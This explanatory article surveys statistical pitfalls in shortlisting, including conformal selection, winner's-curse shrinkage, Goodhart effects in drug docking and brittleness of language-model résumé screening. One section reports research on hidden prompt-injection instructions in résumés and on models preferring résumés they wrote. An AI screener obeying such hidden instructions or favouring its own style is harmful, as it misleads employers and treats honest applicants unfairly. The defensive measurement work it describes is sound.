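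The reasoning depends on exchangeability, which means that the past and new cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. The probability the model gives the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being in the top 90, which would put the true diagnosis on the list. This holds for any model, however poor, but a poor one produces longer lists. It doesn't establish whether doctors choose better with such lists, which can only be tested in experiments with people.

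As with the HIV compounds, the 90% applies to all cases together and can fail for the cases that matter. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) discusses a proposal to send patients with large prediction sets to a human expert and trust the small sets. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients have a one-diagnosis set, and 80 of those sets are wrong. The other 400 patients have longer sets, and 20 of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 10%, but it is 13% for the 600 patients whom no expert will check.

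Jin and Ren fix this by changing which past cases are used for comparison. Suppose a clinic looks only at the ten patients with the highest predicted risk. For each of those ten, the software puts each past patient in the new patient's place and checks whether the clinic would have selected that past patient too. It then builds the prediction set using only the past patients who pass this check. Among selected patients, these sets contain the true answer at the stated rate. The method works for any selection rule that ignores the order of the past cases, including rules that weigh capacity and budgets. In tests on drug discovery and health risks, ordinary prediction sets were wrong too often for some selections and needlessly broad for others, while Jin and Ren's sets met their target.

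The repair leaves fewer past cases to work with. With fewer than nine, a 90% set has to include every possible answer.

### What the guarantees assume

Statisticians call these methods distribution-free because they do not need the model to be accurate or the data to follow a bell curve. The name can make them sound safer than they are, because they all still assume that past candidates resemble new ones and that the recorded outcomes are correct.

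Exchangeability fails whenever the pool changes. Jin and Candès give the example of an employer whose documented candidates from last year were more competent than this year's applicants. Drug laboratories may have tested the molecules that looked most promising, or may be targeting a protein unlike any in their data. Wang and colleagues add that candidates may adapt to the screening. If coaching makes unqualified applicants five times as likely to pass a given score, the p-values will be five times too low, and a list designed for at most 10% wrong picks could have up to 50%. The software would give no warning, because the new applicants' outcomes become available only after the employer has chosen.

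An employer can also break the assumption by choosing what counts as qualified after looking at the comparison data. For instance, if the employer bases the required sales figure on the past candidates in that data, those candidates are no longer comparable with the new ones. The employer can avoid this by setting the requirement in advance or by using separate data to choose it.

Wrong labels carry over into the guarantee. Jin and Candès also tested conformal selection on records of 215 job applicants, treating a job offer as a perfect sign of being qualified. With limits of 20% and 50%, two versions of the method found almost all the "qualified" applicants. But the guarantee only limits the share of shortlisted people who would not have received an offer. If past recruiters favoured the wrong people, the method would reliably find more of them.

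In *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values*, Lee and Ren (2026) relax the first assumption for data that come in groups, such as patients from several hospitals or applicants from several regions. A thousand patients from five hospitals provide much less information about a new hospital than a thousand patients from a thousand hospitals would. Lee and Ren therefore assume only that the hospitals are exchangeable with one another and that patients are exchangeable within each hospital. They offer two ways to limit the false discovery rate under this weaker assumption. One uses random subsampling and usually finds more good candidates, but running it twice on the same data can produce different lists. The other always produces the same list from the same data. Neither method would help if every hospital's patients changed over time in the same direction, because the new groups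 would no longer resemble the old ones.

### Adding diversity and several conditions

A laboratory that selects ten near-identical molecules learns little more than it would from one. But removing near-duplicates from a list can break a guarantee that limits the share of wrong picks. Suppose the limit is 20% and a list of ten has two wrong picks. If the laboratory drops five good molecules because they resemble others on the list, two of the remaining five are wrong, or 40%.

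Nair, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying conformal selections*, solve this by demanding stronger evidence for each candidate as the list gets shorter. They measure the evidence with an e-value, a number that is large for promising candidates. If one counts it as zero whenever the candidate is qualified, it averages at most 1. The false discovery rate stays within a limit *α* if everyone on the list has an e-value of at least

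*m* / (*α* × length of the list)

With 100 candidates and a limit of 20%, each name on a list of ten needs an e-value of at least 50, and each name on a list of five needs at least 100. The method searches for the most diverse list that meets this condition. It also chooses among the many valid ways to calculate e-values from the same data, by a rule that preserves the guarantee.

Nair and colleagues applied it to the same 215 job applicants, hiding gender from the model that predicted quality and using it only to balance the list. The lists were more balanced than those from ordinary conformal selection at every limit tested, but some were much shorter. The benefit was smaller on a drug dataset. By one of two diversity measures, the new lists were only slightly better and often no different. In one simulation with a strict limit, the method did worse than ordinary selection, probably because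 the original list was too short to improve much. An employer who wants a diverse list without losing many names has to accept a higher share of wrong picks.

Guarantees can also fail when an employer or laboratory combines lists. In a simulation by Hao and colleagues, combining two overlapping lists produced 37.7% wrong picks, against a limit of 30%. They propose making one list from the start. If a molecule's value must lie between two bounds, the software scores it once, by how far its predicted value is from the nearer bound, instead of testing each bound separately. In the simulation, this gave 28.7% wrong picks. Another simple method gave 20.1%, but it was more cautious than necessary and would tend to leave out good molecules. For conditions joined by "or", such as a patient's reading being dangerously low or dangerously high, the software puts the p-values for both conditions into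 one ranking and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure once.

### When the outcome depends on the choice

A diagnosis is true or false whatever the doctor does, but the outcome of a treatment depends on which treatment she chooses. If she prescribes one drug, nobody will ever see what would have happened with another. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, therefore build a separate prediction set for each possible action. They then choose the action with the best worst case:

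chosen action = the one with the highest minimum value over the outcomes in its prediction set

Suppose a patient's sets run from 2 to 10 years of survival with surgery and from 4 to 6 years with a drug. The rule picks the drug because its worst case is 4 years, compared with 2 for surgery.

Even if each treatment's sets are right for 90% of patients, the set for the chosen treatment may be right less often. Suppose the surgery sets are too optimistic for 10% of patients and the drug sets are too optimistic for a different 10%. Since the rule favours the treatment with the better-looking worst case, it may choose the treatment with the faulty set for all of these patients. The chosen set would then be wrong for 20% of patients.

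Zheng and Jin instead require the set for the chosen action to contain the actual outcome at the stated rate. This is harder to arrange because the choice itself depends on the sets. They prove that, if this requirement is all a decision-maker knows about the sets' reliability, the best-worst-case rule is optimal for someone who wants the highest minimum outcome that holds with, say, 90% probability. In simulations and on data from an email-marketing experiment, their procedure for building such sets kept its guarantee and achieved better outcomes than existing methods.

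The rule suits people who want to avoid bad outcomes more than they want good ones. If patients survive 8 years on average with surgery and 5 with the drug, many would reasonably choose surgery even though its minimum is lower. They need to see the range and average for both treatments before software reduces the options to one.

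## Why the top of the list is worse than its scores suggest

When someone ranks options by uncertain estimates and picks the highest, that estimate tends to be too high. For example, a rule that picks the treatment with the better prediction tends to pick treatments whose predictions are too optimistic. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero. An option can rank first because it is good or because its error happened to be large and favourable, and usually both contribute.

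The effect is strongest when the options are close in value. Suppose three options are equally good, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will then be 0.85 too high on average. If the true values are 1 apart, the best option gets the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the average excess falls to 0.54. If they are 2 apart, it falls to 0.21. These figures come from a 2007 correction by Smith and Winkler, who had originally published 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

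### Luck and merit among 1,000 candidates

Suppose an employer scores 1,000 applicants whose true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is the applicant's true quality plus an independent error drawn from the same bell curve. The top score averages about 4.6, but the true quality of the applicant who gets it averages only about 2.3.

The sum of quality and error has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest sum is on average about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6, above the mean. Because quality and error follow the same curve, each accounts on average for half of that 4.6.

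If quality and error vary by different amounts, the expected quality of a candidate with a given score is

expected quality = *μ* + *b* × (score − *μ*), where *b* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²)

Here *μ* is the average quality in the pool, *τ*² is the variance of quality and *s*² is the variance of the error. *b* is called the shrinkage factor because it shrinks each score's distance from the average. It is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of quality from score. That slope is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is *τ*², because the error is independent of quality, and the variance of the score is *τ*² + *s*². In the example, *b* is 1 / (1 + 1), or one half.

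The next table shows what happens in pools of other sizes.

| Candidates | Top score | True quality of the top scorer | True quality of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

A larger pool still produces a better winner, but the winner's score overstates its quality by more. Mudd and colleagues (2025) describe the same pattern in online experiments, where companies use one trial both to choose a version of a product and to measure how well it works. The overstatement is larger when measurements are noisier or selection is stricter, and smaller when the true effect is large.

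If all the scores are equally reliable, shrinkage moves them all toward the average by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged, so it doesn't help an employer who only wants to know whom to interview first. It does help if the job needs a quality of at least 3. A candidate who scores 4.6 seems to qualify, but their expected quality is only 2.3, so the employer might keep looking. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes picking the best option from knowing how good the chosen one is, and shows that the best correction depends on which of these is the aim.

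Calibrated scores already correct for the overestimate that comes from picking the highest scorers. If 90% of the candidates who score 0.9 are qualified, 90% is still the right estimate when they are picked for their high scores. But calibration is hardest to check at the top of the list, because few past candidates scored that high.

To calculate *b*, the employer has to separate quality from error, for example by testing a sample of applicants twice. The differences between each applicant's two results give the variance of the error, and subtracting that from the variance of the scores gives the variance of quality. This method detects only errors that change between tests. A biased proxy repeats the same error every time, so the employer would mistake the bias for quality.

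### Unequal reliability

Shrinkage changes the ranking when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose applicant A scores 4 on a short quiz with an error variance of 4, and applicant B scores 2 on a day-long work test with an error variance of 0.25. The shrinkage factor is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 for A and 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 for B. A's expected quality is 0.8 and B's is 1.6, so B is the better choice despite having half the score. *SAGE* (2026) applies the same formula to a system that tests rival prompts for a language model and keeps the winners. The winners' measured gains combined to 29.4%, which is an overestimate because the winners were chosen using those same measurements, so the paper shrinks each gain after selection. The reduction ranges from almost nothing for precisely measured prompts to nearly the whole gain for poorly measured ones.

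An employer who ranks by raw scores will fill the top of the list with the applicants it has measured least accurately. Suppose 500 people take the quiz and another 500 take the work test. About 18 people will score above 4, nearly all of them on the quiz. Their true quality will average about 1, compared with about 2 for the 18 highest scorers on the work test.

The correction puts applicants the employer knows little about at a disadvantage. A quiz-taker has to score four times as far above the average as someone who took the work test to get the same expected quality, so even an excellent quiz-taker will usually miss the list. Giving the work test to the most promising quiz-takers would help them and the employer.

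A second, independent assessment also removes much of the luck. If a reviewer with perfect judgement picks the best of the 20 highest scorers in the original pool of 1,000, the chosen applicant's true quality will average about 3.1, compared with 2.3 for the top scorer and 3.2 for the best applicant in the whole pool. Running the same software again would not help, because it would repeat the same errors.

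### When one large error is enough

All these figures are for errors that follow a bell curve, where very large errors are extremely rare. Heavy-tailed errors reach extreme values much more often. For example, software that reads résumés might get nearly every date right but occasionally turn a two-year job into a twenty-year one.

Suppose that one in every thousand applicants in a pool of a million has a faulty score, whose error has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. Nobody knows which scores are faulty.

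| Cutoff | Applicants above it | Share with faulty scores | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,000 | 0.5% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 13% | 1.9 |
| 6 | 290 | 96% | 0.2 |

Raising the cutoff from 2 to 4 improves the list, but raising it from 4 to 6 fills the list with applicants whose scores are faulty. An applicant who scores 5 has an expected quality of about 2.4, while one who scores 8 has an expected quality of about 0.1. The employer should prefer the applicant who scores 5, even though it cannot tell which scores are faulty.

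*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that as the cutoff rises without limit, the average quality of the candidates above it can fall all the way back to the average of the whole pool. The proof assumes that quality and error are independent, that the error is heavy-tailed, and that extreme quality is sufficiently rarer than extreme error.

How selective an employer can safely be depends on how the errors in the scores are distributed. For errors with thick tails, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) warns that choosing less than about the top half can be counterproductive, even if the correlation between score and quality is 0.9. Choosing the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995, and no practical score comes near that. The warning does not apply to errors that follow a bell curve. In the pool of 1,000, which has bell-curve errors, the top scorer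 is still the best single choice even though the correlation is only 0.71.

The problem is worse if the weakest candidates have the largest errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs such a case, in which true quality falls towards its lowest possible value as the score rises.

### A test on billions of molecules

Drug discovery is a good test of these ideas because laboratories can make the highest-ranked molecules and measure whether they work. Docking software fits a model of each molecule into a pocket on a protein, tries many positions, and roughly estimates how tightly the molecule would bind. Suppliers now offer billions of molecules they have never made but could make to order, so a laboratory can search a far larger pool than before but still tests only a few dozen or a few hundred.

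Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, docked up to 1.7 billion molecules against each of three proteins and drew random subsets of different sizes to see how the top 5,000 changed. For most of the 5,000, scores improved steadily with each tenfold increase in the library. The very best scores improved faster, but because of gaps in the scoring method rather than unusually good fit. In a search of 1.3 billion molecules against the sigma-2 receptor, the software had modelled more than 98% of the top 100 in the wrong chemical form. Such artefacts almost disappeared beyond the top 100,000.

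Lyu and colleagues explain this with arithmetic. If one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact that ranks at the top, a library of a million contains 10 of them and a library of a billion contains 10,000. A laboratory that tests the top 100 would waste 10 tests on the small library and all 100 on the large one. Trial runs on small libraries are unlikely to reveal the problem, because the artefacts are rare.

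Yet larger libraries have produced better results in the laboratory. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026) compares three searches for molecules that block AmpC, an enzyme that helps bacteria resist antibiotics. Of the molecules tested, 2% worked when the library held 99 million molecules, 25% when it held 1.7 billion and 37% when it held 13.2 billion.

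The first of those rates is unreliable because the smallest search tested only 44 molecules, so 2% means a single success. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares the two smaller libraries and reports that the hit rate only doubled, probably because the paper counts weaker effects as successes. It also found that hit rates became stable only after several hundred tests. There is stronger evidence that larger libraries help when equal numbers of molecules are compared. Among 187 high-scoring molecules from each of the two larger libraries, 27 from the largest were strong inhibitors, against 11 from the other. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* also reports more potent molecules from a search of 2.6 billion than from a search of 7 million, although the smaller search tested only 34.

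Large libraries can give better hit rates despite the artefacts because laboratories do not simply test the top-scoring molecules. Mailhot and colleagues found in earlier searches that hit rates peaked at around the top one in 100,000, while artefacts began to appear beyond the top one in a million. In the largest search, they docked only negatively charged molecules, the kind AmpC is known to bind, which left 360 million of the 13.2 billion. About 50,000 scored well enough to consider. The researchers used software to remove those with implausible contacts, grouped similar molecules, dropped any too close to known inhibitors, and inspected the rest by eye. They chose 303, of which the supplier made 241. The 37% is therefore the success rate of a carefully filtered list, and the 241 top-scoring molecules might have done much worse. The evidence also comes from one well-studied enzyme, and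 some of the researchers work for the company that supplied the molecules.

Filters and inspection work best on faults that chemists already recognise. For unfamiliar faults, Lyu and colleagues suggest spreading the tests across the ranking. They picked 20 molecules from each of five ranges, from the top 100 down to those ranked between 100,001 and 1,000,000. In simulations of large libraries, this cut the share of artefacts among the 100 picks from 100% to between 25% and 50%. In their simple example, where 10,000 artefacts occupy the first 10,000 places, 60 of the 100 tests would still go to artefacts. The method also doesn't address ordinary scoring errors, which occur throughout the list.

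Another suggestion is to score the top molecules again with a second method, which need not be better than docking overall as long as it does not favour the same artefacts. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* compares docking with two AI models, Boltz-2 and AlphaFold 3, on 1,293 high-ranking molecules that a laboratory had tested against AmpC. Docking ranked a randomly chosen inhibitor above a randomly chosen failure 76.5% of the time, compared with 68.1% for Boltz-2 and 60.5% for AlphaFold 3. Replacing docking with either model would have made this list worse. Using one of them only to veto suspicious molecules might still help, but the comparison does not test that use.

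### Candidates who aim at the score

Job applicants, unlike molecules, may change the information a system receives about them because they know or guess how it will score them. This strategic response can produce the most damaging pattern of error, since the people least likely to succeed on merit have the most to gain from exaggerating.

Some résumés contain text that software reads but a person looking at the page cannot see. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment-software company hireEZ and flagged 2,030 of them, about 1%. More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained only hidden content such as lists of skills, which can also fool a simple keyword search. About 140 résumés, or 7 in 10,000 of those searched, contained hidden instructions to a language model. Zhang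 and colleagues also mention a 2025 case in which researchers used such instructions to influence the peer review of their papers.

The true rate could be higher or lower than 1%. Manual checks suggested that 14% of the flags were false alarms, which would leave about 1,750 genuine cases. The researchers also read 100 of the résumés that neither of their detectors had flagged and found no hidden text, but a sample that small cannot rule out a rate as high as 3% among such résumés.

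The practice does not seem to be spreading steadily. In the data that goes back furthest, the share of résumés using it stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers learned about the trick. In hireEZ's applicant-matching product, the estimated number of such résumés still grew, because the total number of résumés grew faster than the share fell.

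Hidden text could distort the top of a list even if only 1% of applicants used it. If 10 of 1,000 applicants did so and it always worked, they would take half the places on a shortlist of 20. General-purpose detectors of hidden instructions perform poorly on this text, because a hidden list of skills reads like any other part of a résumé. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that look for differences between the text that software extracts and the page that a person sees. The cheaper one costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, so an employer could afford to check every applicant.

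Applicants can also gain an advantage without trying to deceive anyone. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that language models consistently selected résumés they had written over equivalent ones written by people. This bias remained after the researchers controlled for content quality, and it was stronger in larger models. Someone who polishes a résumé with the same model the employer uses may therefore rank above an equally good applicant who writes without help. Shrinkage cannot correct this bias, because it recurs every time the model is used. Using a different model might, if that model isn't biased towards a similar style.

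Some responses make the score more accurate. For example, a veteran who learns that an employer's software searches for "logistics" may rewrite her military job title in civilian terms, which lets the software detect ability she already had.

Some ways of raising a score also improve the candidate. Suppose an employer announces that it will test applicants on spreadsheets. One applicant spends 20 hours learning to use them and another spends 20 hours memorising leaked questions. Both may gain the same number of points, but only the first will be better at the job. Employers can encourage applicants to learn by choosing criteria that are easier to meet by learning the work than by faking it, such as a realistic work task instead of a list of skills that nobody checks. Applicants also need enough notice, because if they learn of a criterion two days before the deadline, most will only have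 time to reword their résumés.

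## Brittle shortlists: small changes that alter who is listed

A shortlist is brittle if something irrelevant to the target, such as the layout of a file or the order in which software reads the applications, changes who is listed. For example, an applicant who rewords her résumé without adding anything to it should keep the same place in the ranking, but a brittle shortlist might add or drop her because of the new wording. The rank reversals that a new applicant can cause are another form of brittleness.

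Brittleness is different from inaccuracy. A system that always rejects good applicants from small towns is inaccurate but stable. Another system may find the same number of qualified people every time it runs, but not the same people. The employer may not mind, but for people near the cutoff the result is arbitrary.

### Measuring it on a list of 20

A simple measure is the share of the list that survives a rerun or a harmless edit:

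survival = number of names on both lists / length of the list

Suppose an employer runs its software twice on the same 1,000 applications, and 17 of the 20 shortlisted names appear both times, a survival rate of 85%. Two random lists of 20 from this pool would share 0.4 names on average, or 2%. If the pool had only 40 applications, two random lists would share half their names on average, so 85% would be less impressive.

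The share of people who stay on a shortlist after a small change includes both clear cases and close ones. In the next example, the software always lists the same 12 top scorers but in effect picks the other eight at random from 24 people with similar scores.

| Applicants | Number | Places | Chance of being listed in any one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear favourites | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Near the cutoff | 24 | 8 | 33% |
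| Everyone else | 964 | 0 | 0% |

Any two lists share the 12 favourites and, on average, 2.7 of the other names, so survival is about 73%. If all the favourites and half of the other 24 are qualified, each list contains 16 qualified people on average. An employer who checked only precision would get about 80% every time and miss that each of the 24 has a one-in-three chance of being listed, whether or not she is qualified.

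Rerunning the software on the same files detects only shortlist changes that occur when the files stay the same. Software that always gives the same file the same score has a survival of 100%, but it might still drop an applicant who saves her résumé in two columns. To detect this, testers have to edit the résumés themselves and check that each edit leaves the qualifications unchanged.

### Order, wording and layout

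A language model that compares several candidates reads them as one long text, and a candidate's position in that text can affect the answer. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) measured this with four models that anyone can download. For each of 14 jobs in India, they generated a résumé that met every requirement, then removed required qualifications or added preferred ones, so they knew which of two résumés was stronger.

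All four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so 45% more often and Nemotron-3-Ultra 58% more often. When the stronger résumé came first, both models picked it less than half the time, although some of their other answers may have been ties. The researchers also gave the models four résumés in all 24 possible orders. The models were most likely to pick the strongest when it came last, and less likely the closer it was to the top.

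Shopping agents, which choose products on a customer's behalf, have other biases. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models a page with eight products in two rows of four, shuffling the positions and varying the prices, ratings and labels. If the products were identical, an unbiased model would choose each one 12.5% of the time. The researchers estimate that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and one in the middle of the top row about five times as often. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the right. Position still mattered when the models received a plain ranked list instead of an image of the page, so the visual layout cannot be the whole cause.

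Telling the models to ignore position barely helped. Such an instruction can also target the wrong bias. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* used a prompt telling the model not to favour the first candidate, but the models that Roy and colleagues tested favoured the last.

Scoring each résumé separately removes the effect of order, but presentation can still change the result. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, using a public American database of job requirements. They wrote each candidate's résumé in five forms: plain bullet points, a wordier version, paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and text with the kind of damage caused by extracting it from a file with software. An automatic check rejected versions that lost or added a relevant fact. Six small language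 models then scored every résumé on its own, and the researchers compared the scores in pairs.

Changing the presentation altered between 28.5% and 45.6% of pairwise results, depending on the model. These figures include changes between a tie and a preference, so outright reversals may be less common. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored the stronger candidate higher in 78% of pairs, but 29.6% of its results still changed. For Gemma-2-2B, switching to its native prompt format doubled accuracy from 29% to 58% but also raised the share of changed results from 36% to 46%.

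Two keyword methods changed only 4% to 5% of their results, partly because the rewrites kept many of the phrases these methods look for. But they scored the stronger candidate higher in fewer than half the pairs, so their stability was of little use. All the language models in this test were small and dated from 2024 or earlier, and larger ones may do better.

A change with no average effect can still make a large difference to one person's score. Roy and colleagues gave the same résumés different surnames, some of which are associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes. They found no statistically significant difference in scores between the groups. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored one surgeon's résumé 30 under the name Rahul Damor and 70 under Rahul Tiwari, and some other pairs differed in the opposite direction. The researchers selected these examples afterwards, so the examples do not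 show how common such gaps are.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even consistent software can give an applicant a result that depends on an arbitrary choice by its developer. Several different models usually fit the training data about equally well. If a developer starts the training from a different random number or leaves out a few records, the new model may be just as accurate but make its mistakes on different people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

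Two such models could list mostly different people from the first section's pool of 1,000 applicants. Suppose each lists 150 people, including 80 of the 140 who are qualified, so their precision and recall are identical. Because only 140 people are qualified, the lists must share at least 20 of them, but they need not share anyone else. If the employer swapped one model for the other, survival could be as low as 20 of the 150, or 13%.

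Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured how much similarly accurate models disagree about which American defendants would be arrested again. They searched for simple models at most 1% less accurate than the best one. One of these reversed the best model's prediction for more than 17% of defendants, and 44% got a different prediction from at least one of them. The search was designed to find the greatest disagreement, so two models trained without that aim would usually differ less.

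Language models also use the same scale differently. For each of their four models, Roy and colleagues found the score out of 100 that best separated the résumés the model would shortlist from those it would reject. This cutoff was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, although the scores of the last two matched their recommendations only loosely. MiniMax-M3 would therefore tend to shortlist a résumé it scored 65, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro would tend to reject a résumé with that score. An employer who changed models but kept the cutoff could get a much longer or shorter list.

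Multiplicity lets a developer choose, from several equally accurate models, the one that treats groups most evenly. But it also weakens the usual explanation for rejecting an applicant, that other people were better qualified, because another equally accurate model might have ranked her above them.

### Misread grades in Thalamus Cortex

An employer could remove differences in wording and layout by extracting the same set of facts from every application before scoring it. But the extraction can introduce errors, as it did in American medicine.

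New doctors in the United States apply for residencies, hospital posts where they train as specialists. Many residency programmes view the applications in Cortex, software from the company Thalamus. Medical schools use more than 40 grading scales, and among schools that award "honors" for core clinical courses, the share of students who get it ranges from 5% to 99.9%. According to the AAMC, the association of medical colleges that runs the national application service, Cortex extracts these grades from PDF transcripts using optical character recognition, which turns images of text into text. It then shows percentiles so reviewers can compare applicants from different schools.

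Thalamus acknowledged on 6 October, in *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025), that some of the extracted grades were wrong. Ten days later, in *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025), it blamed poor-quality or misaligned documents. Futurism quotes an editorial in the medical journal *The Laryngoscope* that described "persistent errors" that could harm applicants and programmes. Labor Days, an employment-law column, recounts a WIRED report that doctors at a national meeting saw applicants' grades change on the screen. The company's chief executive told WIRED that this was a display problem caused by a user clicking too fast.

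Thalamus maintains the original transcripts were always available and correct. It counted ten reported inaccuracies among more than 4,000 customer enquiries, and said the reviewers had found the right grade in the official documents in every case. Programmes could not filter, sort or automatically reject applicants by the extracted grades, and the company had no evidence that the errors had affected anyone's interviews.

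The ten reports are weak evidence that errors were rare. Applicants could not see their extracted grades, and Thalamus promised a portal for checking them, but not until the following season. The reports had to come from programmes and schools that noticed a discrepancy, so naturally they knew the right grade. A reviewer who relied on the extracted grade would not have noticed an error to report. Thalamus urged programmes to check the transcript, but it had listed analysis of grades "without manual review of a transcript" among the tool's key features.

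After its corrections, Thalamus said the grades were more than 99.3% accurate. At 99.3% accuracy, if each applicant has seven grades and the errors are independent, about 5% of applicants would have at least one wrong grade. If the errors are concentrated in bad scans, fewer applicants would be affected, but those applicants may have several wrong grades.

WIRED also reported a much less certain claim by one applicant, Chad Markey. He had applied to 82 programmes and suspected that software had marked him down for medical leave that his records described as voluntary. He used the company's patents and AI coding tools to build his own version of such a system, then tested it on 6,000 invented applicants. His version strongly favoured a medically accurate description of the leave over "personal reasons". If Cortex worked this way, an applicant's wording could decide whether a hospital considered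 him. But a reconstruction from patents may not match the product, and Thalamus denies that it scored or ranked any applicants that season.

Five of the 82 programmes confirmed to WIRED that they did not use Cortex, but it is unclear how many of the others did. Futurism presents Markey's later success in emailing hospitals directly as further evidence against the software, though a personal email might have helped him whether or not the software was at fault.

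### New patients and new habits: the Epic sepsis model

Scores can also become unreliable when the population changes, even if the software reads every record correctly. Epic, a large supplier of hospital-records software, offers a model that scores inpatients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A score above a chosen threshold triggers an alert, which gives doctors a shortlist of patients. Epic developed the original model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

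In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model scored a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own documents. Of 38,455 hospital stays, 6,971 triggered an alert, and 843 of those involved sepsis, a precision of 12%. The alerts missed another 1,709 cases, for a recall of 33%.

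Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital first. Tuning the cutoff could have raised either precision or recall, but not the 63%, which does not depend on the cutoff. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis rather than from the change of hospital.

COVID-19 was a clearer test of a changed population. Wong and colleagues compared sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals before and after the first cases in 2020. Daily alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Some of the increase was probably justified, because the remaining patients were sicker. But signs that had pointed to sepsis, such as fever and fast breathing, were also common in patients with COVID-19. The University of Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off in April 2020.

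Changes in doctors' habits can have a similar effect. The health news site STAT reported that Epic's original sepsis model treated an order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. If doctors start prescribing antibiotics earlier, a patient's score can rise when their condition hasn't changed. STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had revised the model to rely less on such orders and use a more standard definition of sepsis. Epic also began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

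### Averaging over runs, orders and models

Averaging scores over several runs reduces random variation. Suppose two candidates' long-run average scores differ by 2 points, and each score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5. A single run puts them in the wrong order 39% of the time. Averaging five runs reduces this to 26%, and averaging 20 runs reduces it to 10%. Twenty runs take twenty times as much computation, so an employer might do repeat runs only for candidates near the cutoff.

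Order effects need a different kind of averaging. With two candidates, the software can present them in both orders and record a tie if the answers conflict. Twenty candidates have more than two quintillion possible orders, but 20 orders are enough to put every candidate in every position once. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) also averages over a limited set of orders. It separates the effect of a résumé's position from the effect of its label, because a model may favour whichever résumé carries a certain identifier.

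Neither kind of averaging removes a bias that recurs in every run, such as a preference for polished prose. The employer would get a more repeatable list that still unfairly excludes the same people.

Combining models can help where they make different mistakes. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2022) trained groups of models from different random starting points and withheld a prediction when the models disagreed too much. On several standard datasets, this left no inconsistent predictions while withholding as few as 1.5% of all predictions. A shortlist could have a much higher share of close calls, because the cutoff often falls where many candidates have similar scores.

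Thalamus used a related method on its misread transcripts. It ran them through three OpenAI models, compared the results, and added a second source document for each applicant's grades. The company reported only the accuracy it reached afterwards, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Because all three models come from one developer, they may also misread a blurred grade in the same way.

### Marking near-ties and retesting

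Repeated runs also show which candidates are nearly tied. In the list of 20, the 12 favourites would appear in every run and each of the other 24 candidates in about a third of them. The software could mark those 24 and let the recruiter read all 36 files instead of 20, which is 80% more reading. The employer could instead fill the remaining eight places by lottery, which takes no extra reading.

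Language models are less reliable at declaring ties between candidates. Most of the models tested in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* erred mainly by declaring too many. Allouah and colleagues tested shopping agents by giving one of several otherwise identical products a rating 0.1 higher, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose one of the lower-rated products in 28.7% of trials.

An employer also needs to repeat its tests whenever the model changes. Allouah and colleagues found that the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row, while the official release that replaced it favored the top. A correction designed for the preview version would have made the official release's bias worse.

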